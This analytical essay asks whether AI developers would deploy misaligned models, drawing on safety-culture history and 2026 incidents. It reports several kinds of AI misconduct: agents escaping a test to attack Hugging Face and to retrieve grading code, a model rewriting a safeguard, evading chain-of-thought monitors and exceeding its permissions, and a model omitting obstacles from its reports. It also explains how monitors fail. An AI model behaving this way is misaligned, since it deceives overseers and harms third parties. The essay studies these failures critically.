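Companies that sell AI to other businesses have a commercial reason to make it reliable. A bank or an airline that lets a model talk to its customers may be held responsible for what the model tells them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The sum was only about C$800, but a business with millions of customers has reason to prefer a supplier whose models make fewer such errors. It can also test models from several suppliers and switch, at least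 when it can detect the faults.

A public failure can make a company spend more on safety. A month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If that applied to everything a company ran, a competitor without monitoring could do the same work with 17 per cent less computing (1 − 1/1.2). OpenAI therefore accepted a real competitive disadvantage, but it did so after an embarrassing incident and with early evidence that its next model was more dangerous. We cannot tell how much overhead it would have accepted without either.

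On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the same attack, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It is suing under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and it wants civil penalties and a court order.

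California's allegations against OpenAI are unproved. The company said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Two days after the state filed its suit, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it isolates models during research, tests their alignment before internal use and monitors them afterwards.

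The lawsuit could have opposing effects on companies' incentives. California is trying to hold OpenAI responsible for what happened during testing, before any customer had the models. If it succeeds, companies will have a stronger reason to contain experimental systems. But part of the state's case is that OpenAI broke its own policies and gave false public assurances. Cases like this could therefore encourage companies to promise less and write vaguer frameworks, unless the law also requires specific commitments.

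Leading researchers are another source of pressure, because they are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for staff in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation.

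OpenAI attributes its change of position to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI, so it is unclear how much the researchers achieved. Her examples are also mostly about lobbying, and it is easier to persuade a company to support a bill in Illinois than to delay a product while a rival releases one.

Most pressures towards caution become strong only after something goes wrong. Managers consider them beforehand only if they expect a failure, but they usually know when a competitor has released a better model.

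### What safety culture means

Two companies under the same commercial pressure may respond differently to a warning from an engineer. Researchers often attribute such differences to safety culture, a term from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

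In its first report, the group blamed Chernobyl largely on the reactor's operators, who had switched off protective systems to run a test. In 1992, when the group knew more about the reactor's faulty design, it concluded that the whole Soviet system of designing, operating and regulating reactors had a poor safety culture. Besides careful workers, a good safety culture therefore requires that people who notice a fault can report it to someone who has the power to act and is willing to lose time or money by doing so.

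An organisation can lose these habits without anyone deciding to be reckless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found heat damage to a ring in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They analysed it, concluded that the joint still had enough safety margin, and flights continued. When later flights came back with worse damage, they analysed that too and widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

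Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its original standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Vaughan found that NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, which had come to permit something dangerous. Many people had assumed that the managers broke the rules to keep to their schedule. Pressure to keep flying did matter, because it shaped what everyone regarded as a reasonable amount of risk.

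On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended a delay because cold weather might stiffen the rings. The coldest launch until then, at 53°F (12°C), had shown the worst leak of gas past a ring, and the forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged the engineers to justify the recommendation. They could not prove their case, partly because rings had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Some engineers later said they had felt obliged to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe.

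The presidential commission on the accident found that the evidence had been available. All four flights below 65°F (18°C) had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers and managers had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. The commission also found that the most senior launch officials never heard about Thiokol's objection. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way information gets lost between the layers of a large organisation, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

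A good record is misleading in such cases. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but if the chance of disaster had been 4 per cent per flight, the probability of 24 successes would still have been 38 per cent (0.96²⁴). Even a risk of 10 per cent per flight is too low for 24 successes to rule out with much confidence. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

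An AI company could go through the same process. It finds some misbehaviour in a new model, releases the model, and sees no serious harm. With the next model it finds slightly more. Normalisation lowers the managers' estimate of the risk, while competition raises the risk they will accept. Suppose a company puts the chance of misalignment at 15 per cent and its threshold for deployment is 10 per cent, so it holds the system back. If its estimate drifts down to 12 per cent while a rival's progress pushes the threshold up to 13, the company will deploy the system even though it is as dangerous as before.

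Competition and weak reporting combined in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX. Airbus had begun selling a more efficient version of its A320, and in 2011 Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the new model without simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed such training. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to play down the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

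An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who checked safety on the regulator's behalf knew about this test but did not tell the regulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

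Liability deters a company only from risks that its managers know about. The crashes were so costly that Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid them. This did not protect passengers, because the people who understood the problem and the people who would have feared the cost were not sharing what they knew.

AI developers also check much of their own work. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company's April framework improved on earlier versions, but its governance section is thin and it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

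### Evidence from inside AI companies

The most serious allegations about an AI company's safety culture are in California's complaint, in which the Attorney General claims that OpenAI puts growth and rapid development before safety. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped their test environment and were misusing other people's computers. Ignoring the signs would resemble NASA's treatment of the damaged rings, but missing them would point to poor monitoring, which a company can have even if its staff take safety seriously.

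The state also claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret by itself, because a high count can be a sign of good reporting. Hospitals and airlines, for example, encourage staff to report near misses. Knowing what OpenAI changed after each incident would be more useful, but the state complains that the company has refused to provide such details.

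Changes to safety teams are similarly ambiguous. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site, says Google planned to move about 90 people who assess the risks of its Gemini models from DeepMind to the unit responsible for public policy and government relations. The move could make the assessors more independent of the people building the models, but it could also put them further from the information they need and closer to colleagues whose job is to defend the company.

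In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that many employees are worried about speed and do not expect companies to slow down on their own. It is weaker evidence that managers ignore warnings, since a signatory could trust their own employer and still want a rule that binds its competitors.

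The large number of signatures may even be a good sign, because employees who fear punishment tend to keep quiet. Curi describes how Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, and how several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. At Boeing, people with similar worries mostly wrote to each other. But OpenAI fired three employees at the start of October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi sees this as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent has limits, while OpenAI says the three employees broke the trust it needs to keep its systems safe.

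The most direct report of staff fears was *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and very difficult to control in internal tests. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

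In response, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed out that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. It also argued that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe".

Executives have said publicly that they share some of these worries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, according to Mills. Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by the company's chief executive, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The leaders of both companies therefore very likely know about the danger. They may still act differently from how they talk, especially since both proposals would slow their competitors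 too.

Mills's sources are worth taking seriously about internal tests because some of them have seen the results, but their fears about executives are predictions. The sources also chose to talk to a reporter, which people satisfied with their employer have less reason to do. Each company employs thousands of people, so a reporter could probably find two dozen worried ones even if most of their colleagues disagreed.

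Suppose, using invented numbers, that Axios would have found enough sources for this story with probability 0.9 if executives were neglecting safety, and with probability 0.6 if they were not. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability of neglect from 50 to 60 per cent, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A dramatic report can therefore justify only a modest change of view. A survey of a random sample of staff would be much more informative, as Boeing's survey was.

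The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index to compare companies more systematically. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence about eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A panel of independent experts graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the rest around a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that could match or surpass people.

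The panel relied mainly on published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, although models' results on safety tests also counted. The index rewards companies for having a policy and explaining it well, but the panel had much less information about whether managers follow the policy when a launch is at stake. A company that discloses its problems may also look worse in some areas than a secretive one, although the index gives separate credit for sharing information. A C+ rather than a D is reasonable evidence that a company plans for risk more openly, but nobody has tested whether companies with higher grades are less likely to release a misaligned model.

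Researchers have studied this kind of question in other industries by surveying workers about safety at their workplace and comparing the answers with accident records. When Michael Christian and colleagues pooled such studies in 2009, they found that a work group's shared view of safety was more strongly associated with accidents and injuries than the other factors they examined. AI companies are harder to study this way. Unlike workplace injuries, which are common enough to count, releases of seriously misaligned models are rare or go unnoticed, and the companies do not publish comparable staff surveys. Evidence from frameworks, lawsuits and employees suggests that commercial pressure makes such a release more likely and that a strong safety culture makes it less likely. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so any number a forecaster gives for it is a judgement.

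## Decisions to release a model, withhold it or use it internally

Managers' decisions about particular models are more direct evidence of whether misaligned AI would be deployed than company policies or employees' fears. To interpret a decision, an assessor needs to know what the developer knew about the model's alignment, what reason it gave, what it gave up and what happened afterwards. An assessor learns much more about a company when it withholds a model better than anything it sells, because of a fault many customers would have missed, than when it withholds a faulty model nobody would have bought.

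OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models are unusually well documented. Between early August and mid-November 2026, the company paused work on Astra, released one version, cancelled the next and released a third.

### The pauses of August 2026

On the night of 6 August, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded from new tests that Astra might have reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Astra was still in development and had played no part in the July attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

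Seetharaman reported that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks. The company's accounts describe several overlapping pauses. Right after the July attack, OpenAI halted model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. From 7 August it also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The largest run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not delay the version that OpenAI was about to release.

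The August finding was about what Astra could do and told OpenAI nothing about what it tended to do. It still gave the company reason to be more cautious, because a misaligned model can do more damage if it can break into well-protected systems. In the threshold formula, suppose the harm from deploying a misaligned model rises from 9 to 19 while the benefit of deploying an aligned one stays at 1. The highest acceptable chance of misalignment then falls from 10 to 5 per cent. A company that put the chance at 7 per cent would have deployed the model before the finding but not after it, even with the same opinion of the model's alignment.

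OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It probably lost few sales, since customers could still use its existing flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic did not join in. It said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). (A month earlier, its own Mythos 5 had attacked real targets while running without its usual cyber safeguards.)

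OpenAI slowed down alone, which the simplest race models predict no company will do. But the delay lasted only weeks and followed a public failure, and OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and judged when it had met them. The episode is weak evidence about whether the company would accept a six-month delay, or any delay not prompted by an embarrassing incident.

### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

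OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Two days earlier, it had confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, and had judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it.

OpenAI had mixed evidence about Astra's alignment. Astra did better than Sol on most of the company's tests. One new test began just after an automated reviewer refused an agent's command. The agent could stop, look for a safer method, retry a similar command, or exploit a badly configured setting to get round the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures and reported that Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. But in the simulated coding tasks, Astra had once rewritten a safeguard that blocked it, so the result did not mean the behaviour had disappeared.

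Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought. The company pointed out that most of its evidence of evasion came from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors.

Undetected misbehaviour can become more common even when a new model misbehaves less often than the old one. In a hypothetical example, the old model misbehaves in 20 of every 10,000 tasks and monitors miss 2 of those cases, while the new model misbehaves in 10 and monitors miss 3. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in the simulated coding tasks, but this doesn't rule out a rise in undetected misbehaviour, because an AI monitor raised the flags and may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour.

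OpenAI therefore released Astra with restrictions. A monitoring system checks the model's reasoning and actions, and stops actions that look unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may review the action and let the task continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work.

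OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". If alignment helps sell a model, a company has a reason to invest in alignment, and also a reason to choose tests on which its model does well.

Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company then paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The report does not link these incidents to a particular model, so an assessor cannot count them against GPT-6 Astra.

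### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, a few days after this second training pause, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had been aiming for an October launch. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

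OpenAI knew about these faults because its researchers had raised them during internal testing. Their warning reached managers who could stop the launch, whereas the engineers' objection at NASA in 1986 never reached the most senior launch officials. OpenAI's managers stopped the launch even though the model was more capable than the one on sale and customers would probably have wanted it.

OpenAI lost little by this, however. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra, and Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) mentions two cheaper models that it also released, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with Terra on 26 October, lists tests of whether the model respects the automated reviewer, leaves planted targets alone and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI was evidently judging each model separately, so faults in one did not stop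 the release of the whole generation.

News reports disagreed about how final the decision was. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while the Associated Press called it a delay and quoted Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". For customers, it was closer to a delay, because they received a newer Astra in mid-November. A delay of a few weeks is much weaker evidence of how much profit a company will give up for alignment than the permanent loss of a product would be.

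The timing may also have made the cancellation easier. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI's chief executive had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. A company whose leader calls for a slowdown gains credibility by holding back a model of its own. The safety concerns could still have been real, but OpenAI might have made a different choice at another time.

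On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. OpenAI gave an existing model more opportunities to act without supervision in the same week that it withheld another model, partly for being too ready to act without permission. An assessor who counts only new models would miss this decision. It could increase the risk from GPT-6 Astra even though the model had not changed, because practical alignment depends on where a system is used as well as on how it was trained.

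### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. What it changed in between is not publicly known. OpenAI compared both models with GPT-6 Astra, which allows a rough, indirect comparison of the two. The GPT-6.2 results come from its system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
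|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its work | More deceptive about actions it did or did not take | More likely to omit known obstacles from its reports |
| Other alignment results | Worse at staying within its permissions | Similar on most tests, particularly those of agents' work |
| Decision | Cancelled | Released |

Leaving a known obstacle out of a report is similar to one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company seems to regard such omissions as a form of deception. The fault may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2. Perhaps the decisive problem was GPT-6.1's disregard for permissions, which OpenAI then corrected. OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2, so it may have trusted them to contain a model whose behaviour had improved little. Or the company may have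 become more willing to accept the fault as the delay grew longer. Scores for both models on the same tests would help distinguish these explanations. Without them, an assessor should not assume that OpenAI found a fault in September and repaired it by November.

Comparing each model with its predecessor can also allow small declines to accumulate. If each new model omits 10 per cent more obstacles than the last, and the company considers that acceptable, the rate of omissions will be 61 per cent higher after five releases (1.1⁵ = 1.61), although no single decision looked reckless. This is how Vaughan's normalisation of deviance could work in AI development. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI has some limit on how much worse a new model may be than the last, but such a limit does not prevent smaller declines from accumulating over many releases.

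Similar scores may also hide worse behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading, unchanged results mean that models' actual behaviour is getting worse. For example, suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 50 to 75 per cent and its measured rate of misbehaviour stays at 0.2 per cent, its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise a test has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent.

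The risks of misbehaviour had grown too. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released externally that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to advance AI research. A research assistant that leaves obstacles out of its reports could mislead the people building its successor.

Keverenge reported the day after the launch that early testers had complained that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements. If OpenAI made those improvements after its alignment tests, the published results describe slightly different models from the ones customers received.

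### Misuse and misalignment

Developers also restrict models because people might misuse them, and these decisions are much weaker evidence of how developers treat misalignment. *Path to Astra* distinguishes the danger of a malicious person using the model to attack someone from the danger of the model taking unauthorised actions that no user wanted. An assessor can tell which danger a restriction mainly addresses by asking whether it would still help if no user were malicious.

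| Decision in 2026 | What it restricted | Would it help if every user were honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June | Who could use the models | A little, because fewer users means fewer accidents |
| Restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos models | Who could use a version with fewer safeguards | A little, for the same reason |
| OpenAI's pauses, August | How the company trained and tested its own models | Yes |
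| Limits on advanced cyber work with GPT-6 Astra, September | Who could use those capabilities | A little |
| Monitoring GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, September | Which actions the model could complete | Yes |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | All customers' access to the model | Yes |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company limited the June release at the US government's request, after showing officials what the models could do and how it planned to release them. It began on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI had expected to make the models generally available within weeks anyway, so the request was probably only a small burden. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treats all three models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Governments worry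 most about misuse in these areas, and restricting access to approved users is a natural response. That restriction would have done little about Sol's own tendencies. When OpenAI later tested Sol without its usual cyber safeguards, the model tried to attack the planted target in more than half of the runs.

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos are even more clearly about misuse. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If Anthropic had considered the model too misaligned to release, it would have made little sense to restrict Mythos but sell Fable to the general public.

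Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis for business customers, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit their most cyber-capable model versions to vetted users.

Vetting users can give the most trustworthy ones the version of a model most likely to cause trouble on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute could run Mythos 5 without the safeguards of a general release because it is about as trustworthy as a user can be. Attacks followed, though no malicious user was behind them.

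Still, some safeguards work against both dangers. A filter can block attacks on outside computers whether a person requested the attack or the model chose it. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The agents in its evaluation were running without those safeguards.

Restricting a model to prevent misuse usually costs the developer less than dealing with misalignment, because the company can still sell a guarded version to the public and a less guarded one to approved customers. Misalignment is a property of the model itself, so a serious case can make every copy unsafe to sell. A company's willingness to restrict access to Mythos or to Astra's cyber skills therefore does not show that it would give up a product over misalignment. Of the decisions in the table, only the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra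 involved giving up an external release mainly because of misalignment.

### The Hugging Face attack

No release decision could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were still in an evaluation.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

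This motive resembles reward hacking more than a lasting aim hostile to people, but it was enough to cause a serious attack on another company. An AI system can break out of a test without wanting power for its own sake if something outside would help it score well.

The incident was too large for a single malfunctioning agent to have caused it. But the agents could read one another's messages, so a few may have persuaded many others. For forecasting, the attack is therefore closer to one event with many participants than to 700 independent failures. It also shows a weakness in tests that run one agent at a time, because an agent that would stay within its limits alone may cross them when others already have.

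Carlsmith calls this kind of event "unintentional deployment". The term is useful because it distinguishes such events from those in his main argument, where managers find a misaligned system attractive enough to use. OpenAI's managers did not face that choice in July. They decided to run an evaluation, apparently believing that they had isolated the agents. The relevant incentives were therefore those that affected how much the company was willing to spend on isolation and monitoring before it had a product to sell.

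In July, by California's account, OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from its victim. OpenAI was then concentrating its monitoring on internal deployments and its leading reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and did not monitor every other run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all training and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

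A forecast can include this route with a small change to the arithmetic. Suppose that a misaligned model has a 10 per cent chance of affecting the outside world during training or testing. If it does not, the company has a 30 per cent chance of deploying it later. The total chance that the model affects the outside world, before or after deployment, is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37 per cent. If the company were certain to withhold the model, the chance would still be 10 per cent.

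Meta had this problem as well as OpenAI. According to an August 2026 news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), a model that Meta was developing got onto the internet and hacked another organisation's system. Meta said that an independent testing company had misconfigured the test. Mythos 5 was also with an outside tester when it attacked real targets. Outside testing gives the public a check on developers' claims, but each tester is another place where isolation can fail. A law that required more testing without setting standards for isolation could lead to more such incidents.

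### Internal use

Between testing and release, a developer's own staff use the model. OpenAI tightened its rules for this internal use in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI, a new Astra model must pass alignment tests and then spend a period in restricted use before staff can use it more widely as a coding agent. A model could pass these tests and still fall short of the standard for release to customers.

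A company may keep using a model internally after cancelling its release. OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, but a model that is better at finishing difficult tasks without help could still be valuable to the company's own engineers.

The threshold formula shows why a company might use a model internally but not release it. Suppose that release is worth 1 if the model is aligned and −9 if it is misaligned, which gives a threshold of 10 per cent. Internal use is worth only 0.6 if the model is aligned, but −3 if it is misaligned, because no customers would suffer and fewer people would sue. Its threshold is therefore 0.6/3.6, or about 17 per cent. If managers put the chance of misalignment at 12 per cent, they will cancel the release but let their staff use the model. The decision will look cautious to the public, although the company has deployed a model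 that it considers too risky to release.

Internal use may be more dangerous than this lower cost to the company suggests, because an internal agent can work on the developer's own code, security systems and experiments. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI account of five agents that, on 19 July, built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Agents that can alter evaluations can corrupt the evidence managers use to decide whether a model is safe, which a customer's agent would rarely be able to do.

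Faults in an internal model are also harder for outsiders to find. Customers and independent researchers can test a released model and publish what goes wrong, but the public depends on the company or its employees for information about an unreleased one. Some employees have told Axios that they fear their companies' unreleased systems. Developers may also gain more from internal use as AI does more of the research, because a model can help build the next one. Fewer releases could then mean that companies are becoming more careful, or that they are using their best models more in private.

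An assessor should therefore record separate decisions about testing, internal use and release. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public record is clear only about release.

### Decisions that outsiders never see

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that known misalignment sometimes stops a release. This single case refutes the claim that companies will sell any model that is capable and profitable, but it isn't enough to estimate how often companies withhold a model they know is misaligned.

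The public can't tell from announced cancellations alone how often companies withhold misaligned models. Suppose ten models with known, serious misalignment come up for release over several years. The public would see one cancellation whether the companies cancelled eight and announced only one, or cancelled one and announced it. The companies would have stopped 80 per cent of the models in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

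Companies choose which cancelled models to announce. They have most reason to announce a cancellation when customers were expecting the product, when a reporter has already heard about it, or when they want to demonstrate restraint. The public may never hear of a model that fails its tests early. If there are many such models, companies are more careful than their announcements suggest.

Other omissions from a list of cancelled models make companies look more careful than they are. When tests miss a fault, managers release the model without knowing that they are making a decision about misalignment. Sometimes users find the fault, as they did in 2025 with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI then withdrew. When managers know about a fault and accept it, the evidence may be one line in a long system card. OpenAI knew about one form of misalignment, GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to omit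 obstacles, when it released that model. It also kept Sol on the market after discovering how readily the model attacked planted targets. Neither case would appear in a list of cancellations, although OpenAI could argue that its product safeguards made both risks acceptable.

Detecting misalignment can matter more than how companies respond to it. Suppose 30 of 100 models are misaligned, tests identify 10 of them, and companies cancel 5. The companies have stopped half of the misaligned models they knew about, but only a sixth of all the misaligned ones. They release the other 25 to customers, and in 20 of those cases they aren't being reckless, because the tests missed the misalignment. Even if they had cancelled all 10, they would still have released 20 of the 30 misaligned models.

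To estimate these rates, forecasters would need alignment results for every model that reached a given stage of testing, including those that companies withheld or used only internally. Companies normally publish system cards with the models they release. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults from an interview and a short statement. Forecasters cannot tell from these how often it deceived users or how much worse than GPT-6 Astra it had to be before OpenAI cancelled it.

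## How incentives shape which systems get built

OpenAI's managers could decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company had decided much earlier what kind of system to build. It built a general-purpose agent and trained it to finish long tasks, because customers pay for that. Whether misaligned AI could be built and whether it would be deployed are hardest to separate when a company chooses a design, because an engineer who estimates how difficult it is to build aligned AI is nearly always thinking of the designs that companies already fund.

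In Carlsmith's example, factories make flammable tables only because flammable wood is the cheapest material. A safety expert who tests every table in the shops may conclude that tables are hard to make safe. Even sound tests would not reveal that a steel table would pass, because no factory makes one.

The probability that a newly built system is misaligned is the sum, over all designs, of P(design) × P(misaligned | design). Alignment research mostly changes the second factor, while money largely determines the first. Suppose that agents have a 60 per cent chance of misalignment and specialised tools a 20 per cent chance. If 90 per cent of new systems are agents and the rest are specialised tools, the overall probability is 56 per cent. If only half were agents, it would be 40 per cent, even without any progress in alignment research. An engineer who has studied only agents will estimate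 60 per cent and may wrongly apply that figure to AI in general.

Four choices of design matter most here.

| What pays | What developers build | Possible effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Work that gets done without waiting for people | Agents, instead of tools that only advise | Mistakes become actions before anyone checks them |
| High completion rates on hard tasks | Systems that learn from success at tasks | Training strengthens persistence, even past a limit |
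| Users who like the product and come back | Systems that learn from users' approval | Flattery can score better than accuracy |
| Lower computing bills | Systems that do less of their reasoning in text | Overseers have less evidence of why a system acted |

### Agents and tools

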